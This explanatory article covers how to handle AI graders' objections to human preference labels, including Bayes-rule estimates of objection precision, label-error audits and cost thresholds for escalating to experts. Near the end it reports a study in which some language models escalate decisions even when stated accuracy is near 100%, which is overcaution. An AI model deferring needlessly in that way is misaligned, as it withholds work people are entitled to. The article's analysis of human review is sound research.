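# When an AI Grader Disputes a Human Label: Rules for Ignoring, Escalating or Overriding

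## What can be done when an AI grader objects to a human label?

In preference labelling, people compare two or more outputs of an AI system and choose the one they find better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect thousands or millions of these judgments. They use some to train models to give answers people prefer, and others as an answer key for testing finished models. Labellers get tired, misread instructions and disagree with one another, so developers have a second person check a share of the labels. Many developers now give part of the checking to AI models, which can review every label at a fraction of the price. These models will disagree with some of the labels, and someone then has to decide what to do with the disputed ones.

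### From a comparison to a reward model

An annotator reads a prompt (a question or instruction of the kind a user might type) and two answers to it, consults written guidelines, and records which answer is better. This record is the *human label*. A reviewer checks a sample of the labels, and a senior reviewer or subject expert rules on cases the others cannot settle.

*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes how 29 professional annotators labelled Chinese preference data, each completing about 40 three-way comparisons a day. Two annotators labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the case using the guidelines. Serious disputes went to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team, and finally to the algorithm's developers. The delivery team re-checked 30% of the finished labels, the operations team made its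 own 30% check, and a later reviewer could reject a label that an earlier one had approved.

The finished labels train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would like better. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

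where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, which pulls the score of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. If someone swaps the words "chosen" and "rejected" on a pair, that pair pulls the scores the opposite way. Developers then use the reward model to steer the training of the chatbot, so a label can affect answers that no annotator ever saw.

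### How an AI grader checks a label

The AI grader checks a label after a human has assigned it. The grader may be a general language model with grading instructions (an "LLM judge") or a reward model from an earlier round. It can do the check without seeing the human label. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three language models each produced their own label, and a person reviewed a sample of the cases where the majority answer differed from the existing label.

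A grader makes an *objection* when its verdict differs from the human label. To check for objections with a reward model, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computes σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) for each labelled pair and lets the pair through if the result is above 0.5. An objection doesn't establish whether the grader or the human is wrong, but some cleaning methods treat it as proof of a labelling error. One of the methods compared in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) counts a label as incorrect whenever an LLM judge gives the rejected answer the higher score.

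A grader can return a confidence and sometimes a rationale along with its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded malformed outputs and took the most common verdict, using the share of remaining runs that gave it as the confidence. The fact-checker also returned the evidence it had found on the web and its reasoning about each claim. A typical reward model returns only scores, so a reviewer can see that it disagrees with the label and by how much, but not why.

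### One disputed comparison

Suppose a tenant pastes in a clause from a lease and asks for a two-sentence summary. Answer A is two sentences long and says the tenant may leave early with two months' notice. Answer B is five sentences long and adds that leaving early costs a month's rent. The annotator picks A. The grader picks B in 42 of 50 runs, a confidence of 0.84, and its rationale is that A omits the fee.

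Whether the annotator or the grader is right depends on the clause. If it charges no fee, B made one up and the annotator was right. If it charges a month's rent, A would mislead the tenant about the fee, and the grader was right under guidelines that rank accuracy above length. If it charges three months' rent, both answers are misleading and neither should be preferred. The person running the pipeline doesn't know which case applies when the objection arrives.

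The simplest response is to *ignore* it. A remains the chosen answer, the reward model trains on it, and nobody opens the lease again.

Asking a second annotator costs somewhat more. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for choosing the next check on an existing label, distinguishes two requests that are easy to confuse. *Inspect* asks another judge whether the present label holds up, but keeps that label whatever the answer. *Relabel* asks for a new label and replaces the old one if the two differ. In JABER, later judges need not see what earlier ones decided. Getting a fresh opinion on the lease requires a *relabel* request with the first label hidden.

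The grader's verdict should also stay hidden from the annotator. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. Their task was fact-checking, but the same concern applies here, because an annotator who switches to B on seeing "0.84" adds very little information beyond the grader's verdict.

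The result of majority rule also depends on whether the grader's vote counts. If it does, the first annotator and the grader are tied at one vote each, so the second annotator decides the matter alone, and majority rule is equivalent to Relabel. If only people's votes count, a second annotator who picks B ties with the first, and the case has to go further anyway.

To *escalate* is to send the item to another judge, normally a senior reviewer or an expert, whose final decision is the *adjudication*. For example, a property lawyer reads the clause and rules for A, B or neither. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, an expert reviewed the items where people and a language model had disagreed, and the expert's rulings became the reference labels. Some of the model's objections were correct. For instance, the annotators, working through large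 batches, had missed the label "vegetarian" on an Italian speaker's complaint that something did not look vegetarian.

To *override* is to replace the human label with the grader's verdict without a further human decision. Software marks B as chosen and A as rejected. Liu and colleagues did something close to this. They took pairs from a pool of 14 million that their filters had discarded, reversed the preferences, and added them to 26 million curated pairs. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This is weak evidence for overriding people, because most of their raw data had never carried a human label.

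The operator can also drop the item. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. Dropping items takes little effort and adds no new errors to the data, but it removes sound labels along with bad ones. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of preference pairs, in which the crudest treatment deleted all 8,344 pairs flagged by a first filter. A closer second check cleared 4,969 of them, about 60%.

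Finally, the operator can record the item as unresolved. It stays on file without a final label, and someone can return to it when the guidelines improve or an expert has time. Yang and colleagues penalize this outcome to discourage systems from leaving hard cases unresolved. An unresolved item, on which nobody has reached a judgment, differs from a tie, which is a judgment that the two answers are equally good. Wen and colleagues gave their annotators a "same" option for ties.

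The table follows the lease through each action.

| Action | The human was right | The grader was right | Neither answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Correct label stays | Wrong label stays | False preference for A stays |
| Ask a second annotator, who relabels blind | Correct label stays if the second annotator also picks A | Correction if the second annotator picks B | Arbitrary choice, unless the form allows a tie |
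| Escalate to an expert | Correct label stays, at the price of expert time | Expert corrects the label | Expert can record a tie |
| Override | Correct label disappears | Correction at almost no cost | False preference for A becomes a false preference for B |
| Drop | Dataset loses a correct label | Error goes, and so does the useful comparison | False preference goes |
| Record as unresolved | Correct label goes out of use but remains on file | Error goes out of use, correction waits | No false preference, but no recorded tie either |

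The expert's row assumes that the expert reads the clause properly, which is likely and by no means certain.

Ignoring and overriding have opposite results in the first two columns, so the choice between them depends largely on how often the human label is wrong when the grader objects. In the third column, neither answer is better, so the human label and the grader's verdict are both wrong. A grader could therefore be right to object in most cases and still be a poor replacement for the annotator. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases from their mathematics by allowing only two labels, "A is better" and "B is better", one of which must be true. Real data does include such cases, and the HH-RLHF audit, which reversed 2,890 pairs, deleted 974 others because both answers were faulty. The audit's second stage appears to have relied on a language model, so these figures reflect one system's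 judgments, and an expert might have judged differently.

### Two meanings of "override"

Writers on this subject use "override" both for a grader replacing a person's label, as when B replaces A in the lease case, and for a person looking at a grader's objection and rejecting it. *AURA* (2026) has people override the grader. An LLM judge first chooses between two answers, people review a limited number of its choices, and the human label corrects the judge's where the two differ.

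From here on, *override* means only that the grader's verdict replaces the human label without a person deciding. If nobody examined the objection, the operator ignored it. If an expert examined it and upheld the annotator, the expert adjudicated in favour of the human label. Label A stands in both cases, but only the expert's review produces evidence about whether the grader's objections are useful. If the expert rules for B, the label changes, but this is not an override because a person made the decision.

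### Training sets and test sets

The damage a wrong label does depends on the kind of dataset. Among a hundred thousand training pairs, one wrong label has little effect because the other pairs mostly outweigh it, and developers can discard some doubtful items without much harm. In the HH-RLHF audit, deleting every flagged pair achieved most of the improvement of the more careful treatment, even though more than half of the deleted pairs were apparently sound. Averaging over many pairs does not correct an error that repeats, such as a grader's bias toward longer answers on every item.

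In a test set, each label decides whether a model earns a point. If a grader has overridden some of the labels, the answer key leans towards that grader's habits, and models with the same habits score higher than they should. A model's suggestions can have this effect even when people make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on subjective labelling in which some annotators worked alone and others reviewed suggestions from a language model. GPT-4's average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.47 against the labels of the unaided annotators, but significantly higher against the labels of people who had seen the suggestions.

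*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, takes its labels from LLM judges and acknowledges that this could be circular. It defends the choice partly by noting that only one of the 19 models tested helped produce the labels. This addresses the problem of a model grading its own work, but does less to address models that resemble the judges. However, the paper also reports consistent rankings among classifiers that share no architecture or training data with the judges.

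Dropping disputed items avoids replacing a person's verdict with a machine's, but it limits what a test set can measure. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) keeps only the pairs on which a human checker confirmed the automatic preference. This removes the items on which people and automatic scoring disagree, so developers can learn little from the remaining test about how a grader handles such items. A developer might reasonably let a grader override labels in training data but send the same objection to an expert when it concerns a test item.

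### Expert time against unnoticed loss

Experts cost money, so not every objection can go to one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect human oversight to remain expensive and look instead to cheaper AI judges that ask for further guidance when unsure.

Having people review every dispute would be expensive. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge re-labelled 7,838 texts that people had already marked as hateful or not, and disagreed with them on 1,066, or 13.6%. At that rate, a million preference comparisons would produce about 136,000 disputes, though the rate for preference data may be higher or lower. Wen and colleagues' 29 annotators, each reviewing 40 comparisons a day, would need about 117 working days to go through them if they did nothing else. Those annotators had bachelor's degrees, and a property lawyer's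 time would cost more.

Software could override all 136,000 labels in minutes, but machine checking without people can bring little benefit. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of filtering new preference pairs in the first round of their project, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. An automatic override can erase the kind of human judgment that improved their data most, and the data won't show that this has happened. Once B is labeled "chosen", the lease comparison looks like any other pair, and the reward model learns from it in the same way. Nobody has a reason to check the lease again unless the operator has kept the original label and asks experts to review some of the replaced ones.

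## How often is the human label wrong when the grader objects?

The operator can't tell whether the grader is right about the lease label, but can estimate how often similar objections are right. *Objection precision* is the share of objections in which the human label is wrong. At 90%, overriding the human label at every objection fixes nine wrong labels for each correct one it replaces. At 30%, it replaces more than two correct labels for each wrong one it fixes.

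A grader that is right 95% of the time won't necessarily be right in 95% of its objections, because objections are not a typical sample of its verdicts. They include every mistake the grader makes on a correctly labelled item and exclude the many items on which it and the annotator are both right.

### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Suppose every comparison has one correct label, A or B. Let h be the probability that the annotator picks it and g the probability that the grader does, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. With only two labels, the grader objects whenever exactly one of the two is right. If the human label is wrong, this happens with probability g. If the human label is right, it happens with probability 1 − g. Bayes' rule combines these with the chance that the label was wrong to begin with, which is 1 − h:

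P(label wrong, given an objection) = (1 − h)g / [(1 − h)g + h(1 − g)].

The same result is easier to use as odds:

odds that the label is wrong = (1 − h)/h × g/(1 − g).

The odds that a disputed label is wrong are the odds of a human error before anyone consults the grader, multiplied by a factor that depends on the grader's accuracy. For a 95% accurate grader, that factor is 19. A 95% accurate annotator starts with odds of 1 to 19 of having erred, so the objection raises the odds to 1 to 1 and is as likely to be wrong as right. An 85% accurate annotator starts at 15 to 85, and the same objection raises the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% chance that the label is wrong.

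The table gives the expected counts per 1,000 labels.

| Annotator's accuracy | Grader's accuracy | Objections | Label wrong | Grader wrong | Objection precision | Both wrong, no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 185 | 142.5 | 42.5 | 77% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 98% | 95% | 68 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 1 |

The grader's accuracy is the same in all three rows, and only the annotator's changes. Suppose a team retrains its annotators, raising their accuracy from 85% to 95%, and keeps its old grader. The number of objections falls by about half, but only half of the remaining objections are right. An automatic override set up before the retraining would now replace as many correct labels as wrong ones.

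Operators rarely know h, but they can estimate it from how often two annotators working separately agree. Under the same assumptions, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability h² + (1 − h)². *Cheems* required 90% agreement, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94.7%. The conversion is rough because those annotators compared three answers at a time and could record ties, and it overestimates accuracy if annotators share mistakes. Still, it puts a well-run labelling project close to the middle row of the table.

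The number of objections is a poor guide to how often the human label is wrong when the grader objects. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that an LLM judge disagreed with 13.6% of the human labels. A 95% accurate annotator and a 90.4% accurate grader would produce that rate, and the human label would be wrong in 33% of the disputes. If the annotator and the grader swapped accuracies, the rate would be the same, but the human label would be wrong in 67% of the disputes.

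### When both make the same mistake

The formula multiplies the annotator's error rate by the grader's accuracy. This assumes the grader is as accurate on the items the annotator gets wrong as on the others, which is often false. A badly drafted lease clause can mislead both, and so can a shared bias, such as favouring longer answers.

To drop the assumption, let c be the share of items on which both are wrong. Independence would make c equal to (1 − h)(1 − g). In general, the annotator alone is wrong on (1 − h) − c of the items and the grader alone on (1 − g) − c, so

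objection precision = [(1 − h) − c] / [(1 − h) + (1 − g) − 2c].

With two possible labels, the grader and the annotator agree whenever both are wrong, so their shared errors never appear as disputes. Removing these errors lowers both error counts equally, so whichever of the two made more errors overall also made more among the disputes. Objection precision is therefore above one half exactly when the grader is more accurate than the annotator on the items they both labeled, however strongly their errors are correlated. If both are 95% accurate, the grader is right in half of their disputes.

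Correlation between the annotator's and the grader's errors affects what the grader misses more than it affects the precision of its objections. If the 85% accurate annotator and the grader are both wrong on 30 labels in 1,000 instead of 7.5, the grader makes 140 objections, of which 120 are right, so precision rises from 77% to 86%. An operator watching only the disputes would conclude that the grader had improved, although it overlooks four times as many errors. If all 50 of the grader's mistakes fell on items that the annotator also got wrong, precision would be 100%, but a third of the annotator's 150 errors would go through without an objection.

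### The 2024 audit of factual labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic measurement in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They studied labels for factual consistency, which record whether a text agrees with its source, and sampled 160 items from each of four public datasets: MNBM (news summaries), BEGIN (replies in a dialogue), VitaminC (claims checked against Wikipedia) and PAWS (paraphrases).

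The researchers ran four language models on these items, each with four differently worded prompts, but their main results come from an ensemble of only the two stronger models, GPT-4 and PaLM2. Each model answered 0 for inconsistent or 1 for consistent, and they averaged the probability of each answer over models and prompts. The ensemble's verdict was the answer with the higher average, and its confidence was that average.

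Two of the paper's authors then re-annotated every item on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, however confident the ensemble was. They worked separately from a shuffled list that showed neither the original label nor the ensemble's verdict. They agreed on 75.7% of items at first, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Most of the changes (69.3%) went from "consistent" to "inconsistent" because one annotator had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed, so careful readers who know the guidelines evidently miss things on a first pass too.

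The percentages in the table are theirs. The counts and the precision follow by arithmetic.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label wrong | Objections that were right | Objection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 27 of 63 | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 34 of 55 | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 13 of 28 | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 10 of 36 | 28% |

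Across all four datasets, 84 of the ensemble's 182 objections (46%) were right. Overriding every label it objected to would have corrected 84 labels and made 98 correct ones wrong, leaving the data slightly worse.

The samples are small, but the gap between the best and worst dataset is probably real. The rough 95% interval for the share of disputed human labels that were wrong is 49% to 73% for BEGIN and 16% to 44% for PAWS. The formula predicts this difference. Among the disputed PAWS items, the ensemble made 26 errors and the original annotators only 10. Five people had labelled each PAWS item, and a single annotator's label matched the majority's 94.7% of the time. On BEGIN, the ensemble made 21 errors and the annotators 34. For example, one BEGIN source passage introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The original annotators labelled the reply, "She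 is the nominee in 2016", inconsistent with the source. The ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed that the reply was consistent.

The ensemble's objections were much more likely to be right when it was highly confident. When it was more than 95% confident that the label was wrong, over two-thirds of its objections were right. At lower confidence, the experts often sided with the original label, though they still found some labelling errors.

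Nahum and colleagues also tried the method on weaker human labels. They used SummEval, a dataset of news summaries rated by both crowd workers and experts, and tested the crowd's median score against the experts'. They counted an objection only if the models' score differed from the crowd's by more than one point on a five-point scale. In every confidence band, the experts' score was closer to the models' more often than to the crowd's. The researchers did not call the crowd's scores errors, because these ratings have no single right answer. They also used newer models here (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash), so the weaker labels may not explain all of the difference, but its direction fits the first row of the table of expected counts.

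### The labels that nobody disputed

The audit counted 458 of the 640 labels as correct without expert review because the ensemble agreed with them. The 84 errors that the experts found (13% of the sample) are a minimum, since the audit would miss any contradiction that both the annotator and the ensemble overlooked.

Having the experts review only disputed items doesn't affect the estimates of objection precision, which depend only on those items, but it does affect the grader's measured accuracy. Every label the experts changed then agreed with the ensemble, so the ensemble's score could only rise. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 on the original labels to 0.83 on the corrected ones, and PaLM2's from 0.71 to 0.81. Much of this gain is probably real, because the experts didn't see the verdicts. But if they had also reviewed the undisputed items, every error they found there would have counted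 against the ensemble, and the gain would have been smaller.

The remedy is a random audit, in which experts review randomly selected items whether or not a grader objected to them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests one such method, which combines the verdicts of several LLM judges with human labels for randomly selected items. Its estimates remained statistically valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. Validity depends on the random selection, and the quality of the judges affects only how many human labels the method needs. The method treats the human label as the truth, so an operator checking human labels would use expert rulings as the truth instead.

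If experts review 300 randomly drawn undisputed labels and find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all undisputed labels are wrong.

### Objections that a fault exists, and objections that it does not

The calculation above used one accuracy for the grader and one for the annotator. This is reasonable for comparing two answers shown in random order, because the labels A and B are interchangeable. But when the labels mean "this text contains an error" and "it does not", a grader may be much better at objecting to one label than to the other.

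*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of human-labelled news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, and asked each model to quote any claim that the source article did not support. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 of the 235 QAGS-C items and 242 of the 1,600 SummEval items. Two of the authors adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C disagreements and the first 100 from SummEval. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

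| The objection | Adjudicators agreed, QAGS-C | Adjudicators agreed, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains an unsupported claim that the label missed | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| The summary is sound, although the label reports an unsupported claim | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |
| All objections | 22 of 41 (54%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

For QAGS-C, the two rows above the bottom row suggest accepting nearly every claim of a missed error and keeping the label in most of the other disputes. The bottom row alone does not show this difference.

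The second kind of objection may have done better on SummEval partly because of how the original ratings were combined. In the version of SummEval used here, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score. If even one expert gave it a 4, it is labeled as containing an error. QAGS-C instead uses a majority vote on each sentence, so one strict reader cannot decide the label alone.

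Other features of the study probably inflate the numbers. The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' verdicts, along with the quoted passage and the reason. Jain and colleagues had found that raters rely too heavily on an AI assistant when they see this kind of material. A quoted passage gives the adjudicator something specific to find fault with, while a verdict of no error comes with nothing comparable. When the two adjudicators could not agree, a majority vote settled the label, counting their two votes, the original label and both models' verdicts. If both models had objected, their side won every such vote three to two.

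Of the labels that experts overturned in the blind audit by Nahum and colleagues, 58% changed to "consistent", whereas Atasoy and colleagues changed 72 of their 100 overturned labels to "hallucinated", meaning that the summary contains an unsupported claim. The datasets and the mix of labels differ, so this contrast doesn't prove that seeing the models' arguments influenced the adjudicators, but it is a good reason to trust the 54% and 78% less than figures from blind adjudication.

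### A blind adjudication with stronger graders

GPT-4 and PaLM2 are old models, and a better grader should be right more often when it objects. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjudicated the objections of two current graders, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. JEV is a cheap commercial grader that returns a probability for each label and no text. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model and was the most expensive grader in their study.

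The study used 990 items from three public benchmarks. RewardBench (400 items) and JudgeBench (350) contain pairs of answers, with one marked as better. HaluEval (240) contains single answers marked as supported or unsupported by given evidence. At least one of the two graders disagreed with the supplied label on 163 items. A member of the research team ruled on these 163 and on 20 controls, on which both graders had agreed with the label. The annotator's packet did not show the labels, the graders' verdicts or which items were controls. For a pair, the annotator could pick the better answer or say that both were acceptable, neither was, or it was impossible to tell.

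The original plan was for a second person to rule on all the items too. A language model did this instead, and an author decided the 39 items on which it differed from the first annotator. A person therefore made every final ruling, but most rest on one person's judgment.

The table covers the 55 items on which both graders disputed the label.

| Benchmark | Label disputed by both graders | Label upheld | Label overturned | No clear answer |
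|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

GPT-6 also objected to some labels that JEV accepted. Counting these as well, 28 of its 32 objections on HaluEval were right (88%). On JudgeBench, 2 of 24 were right (8%), 5 were wrong, and 17 had no clear answer. Precision differed this much even though the grader and the adjudication procedure were the same, so a developer who measured it on one dataset and applied it to another could be badly wrong.

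The origin of the labels explains much of this. HaluEval pairs each question with one correct and one hallucinated answer, and the label records which one the grader receives. In 23 of the 24 overturned cases, the answer that was meant to be false was supported by the evidence. The 88% therefore reflects a fault in how the dataset was built, not misreading by annotators. JudgeBench tests objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and its labels come from known solutions rather than preferences. Very few of those labels are wrong, so few objections to them can be correct. RewardBench's labels have mixed origins. None of the three therefore gives a clean estimate for labels made by paid annotators, though all three show how strongly precision depends on label quality.

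When a weaker grader checks very good labels, most of its objections can be wrong, as JEV's were on JudgeBench. JEV disagreed with the label on 75 of the 350 pairs, and the adjudication supported one of those objections. If 1% of the labels were wrong and JEV were 79% accurate, the formula would predict a precision of about 4%, or three correct objections in 75. Overriding the label whenever JEV objected would have corrected one label and made 60 sound ones wrong.

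A more prominent figure in the same paper concerns disputes between two graders. JEV and GPT-6 gave different verdicts on 69 JudgeBench items, and adjudication found GPT-6 correct on 57 of them. GPT-6 had agreed with the supplied label on 56 of those 57, so in those 56 cases the label was right and JEV's objection was wrong. Quoting "57 of 69" as the precision of GPT-6's objections would treat evidence for the labels as evidence against them.

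Unlike the 2024 audit, the controls check for wrong labels among items the grader did not dispute. Adjudication upheld the label on 18 of the 20 controls and reached no clear answer on the other two. This is only weak reassurance, because finding no wrong labels among 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, which would be around 115 undetected errors in the 827 undisputed items. Li and colleagues also say their audit was not random.

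Correcting the labels also reversed the ranking of the two graders, so a buyer who relied on the original labels would have preferred the worse one. On the supplied HaluEval labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. On the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. Most of GPT-6's apparent errors were errors in the supplied labels.

### Preference labels

The evidence is weaker for human preference labels, which are the main concern here. The audit of HH-RLHF human preferences in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among flagged pairs as among random ones, but it used a language model to confirm them.

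The RewardBench part of the blind adjudication comes closest. It contains ordinary comparisons of chat answers as well as safety and reasoning items, and a person made the final rulings. Where both graders objected, that person overturned 5 of the 14 labels, upheld 4 and found no clear winner in 5. Fourteen items are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that having no clear winner, an outcome the formula leaves out, can be as common as either of the other two.

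As in the lease example, overriding the label doesn't help when neither answer is better. On RewardBench, adjudication failed to confirm the label in 10 of the 14 cases, but it supported the graders' alternative in only 5. On JudgeBench, it failed to confirm the label in 11 of 15 cases and supported the graders' alternative in only one.

The reference is also less stable for preferences. The human annotator and the language model that made the second pass agreed on 92.9% of items on HaluEval but 58.0% on RewardBench, where Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The model may have been a poor annotator, or the items may have had no single right answer. Either way, another adjudicator might have counted a different number of objections as correct.

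If an adjudicator's errors are unrelated to the grader's, they push the measured precision towards one half. Suppose that 80% of a grader's objections are right and that the adjudicator judges 90% of objections correctly. The adjudicator will correctly confirm 72% of the objections and mistakenly confirm another 2%, so the measured precision will be 74%. If the true precision is 30%, the same adjudicator will measure 34%. Shared bias is more damaging because it only raises the measured precision. An adjudicator who favours long answers as much as the grader does will confirm objections that a careful reader would reject.

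Since precision varied from 8% to 88% for a single grader, a team needs to measure it on its own labels before setting an override rule. It can draw 100 objections at random and have an expert judge each item without seeing the human label or the grader's verdict, with "no clear winner" as an option. This gives an estimate within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a grader that is right in 80% of its objections from one that is right in half. A team that plans to treat some objections differently, such as those above 95% confidence or those claiming a missed error, needs a separate sample of about 100 for each group.

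## How do the costs of review and of error set the thresholds?

What to do with a disputed label depends on the probability that it is wrong, the cost of a wrong label, the cost of an expert review and the expert's accuracy. Suppose a team finds that 45% of a group of disputed labels are wrong, and each wrong label does $20 of damage. The team should have every label checked if an expert charges 50 cents per label, but should keep the human labels and accept the errors if the expert charges $50.

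### The rule for two labels

Let p be the probability that a disputed human label is wrong, c the cost of a wrong label in the finished dataset, d the cost of one expert review, and a the probability that the expert rules correctly. Assume again that there are only two possible labels and one of them is right, so the grader is right whenever the human is wrong. The expected costs are

- ignore: pc
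- override: (1 − p)c
- escalate: d + (1 − a)c.

The cost of escalating doesn't depend on p, because the team pays for the review in every case and the expert has the same error rate whichever side was right. Ignoring is cheaper than escalating when pc < d + (1 − a)c. Dividing by c gives p < t, where

t = d/c + 1 − a.

In the same way, overriding is cheaper than escalating when 1 − p < t, that is, when p > 1 − t. The team should therefore ignore the objection if p is below t, override the label if p is above 1 − t, and escalate in between.

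If t is one half or more, there is no range between the two thresholds, so the team should never escalate. Even a label that is as likely to be wrong as right isn't worth a review. The team instead ignores the objection if the label is probably right and overrides the label if it is probably wrong. With an expert who charges $10 and is right 95% of the time, t is at least one half whenever a wrong label costs less than about $22.

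The threshold t also stays above 1 − a, where a is the expert's accuracy, however harmful a wrong label is. If labels each have a 3% chance of being wrong, an expert who is 95% accurate would introduce more errors than they removed. The formula is probably too pessimistic about experts here, since they presumably make fewer mistakes on easy items than on hard ones.

### An example with 2,000 objections

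Suppose a review costs $10, a wrong label costs $60, and experts are right 95% of the time. Escalating an item then costs $13 on average, which is the $10 fee plus a 5% chance of losing $60. The lower threshold t is 0.217 and the upper threshold is 0.783. The team has sorted its 2,000 objections into three bands by how often similar labels turned out to be wrong.

| Band | Objections | p | Ignore, per item | Override, per item | Escalate, per item | Cheapest |
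|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 0.15 | $9 | $51 | $13 | Ignore |
| Middle | 700 | 0.45 | $27 | $33 | $13 | Escalate |
| High | 300 | 0.85 | $51 | $9 | $13 | Override |

The next table compares this banded rule with treating all the objections alike.

| Policy | Expert reviews | Wrong labels at the end | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all | 0 | 720 | $43,200 |
| Override all | 0 | 1,280 | $76,800 |
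| Escalate all | 2,000 | 100 | $26,000 |
| Banded rule | 700 | 230 | $20,800 |

The banded rule is the cheapest, but it leaves more than twice as many wrong labels as sending everything to an expert. Removing the extra 130 wrong labels would take 1,300 more reviews and cost $13,000, or $100 per error. Leaving an error in place costs $60, so the team is better off keeping them.

Sorting the objections into bands saves $5,200 here. Over all 2,000 objections, 36% of the human labels are wrong. A team that knew only this average would send every objection to an expert, because escalating costs $13 per objection, compared with an expected $21.60 for ignoring and $38.40 for overriding.

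### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule for machines that read printed characters. A machine could name a character or reject it, which avoided a guess but had its own cost. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and the relation between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) restates the rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection.

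With two classes, the rule has the same three regions as the one above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a single rejection cost, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine picks one class if the other's probability is below that fraction, and rejects if neither probability is that low. For disputed labels, the two classes are "the human label is right" and "the human label is wrong", and t replaces the rejection cost, differing only in that it includes the expert's mistakes as well as the fee.

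The same paper notes that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. In the example, the team overrides at 0.85 and would do the same at 0.95, so it only has to correctly place each group of objections below 0.217, between 0.217 and 0.783, or above 0.783. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using several thresholds tied to the classes. A team could similarly set one threshold for objections that an error was missed and another for objections that there is no error.

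In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived the equivalent rule for a language model that can act on its own answer or pass the case to a person. The model should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). They treat the person's preference as the truth, which amounts to setting a = 1. In the example, this would raise the override threshold from 0.783 to 0.833, because a perfect expert is worth consulting more often.

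They also tested where models set the threshold when they aren't given a cost. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. Each model then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. According to the line fitted to its choices, Llama 3.3 70B would escalate more than half the time even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

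When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, its share of optimal choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. Letting it reason more as well raised the share to 87.1%. Newer models may do better, but a team doesn't need to ask the grader whether to escalate, because ordinary software can compare a measured p with two thresholds.

### What an expert review costs

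The usual estimate of d is review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when to send content-moderation decisions to people, calculates review cost this way. Published rates and times vary widely.

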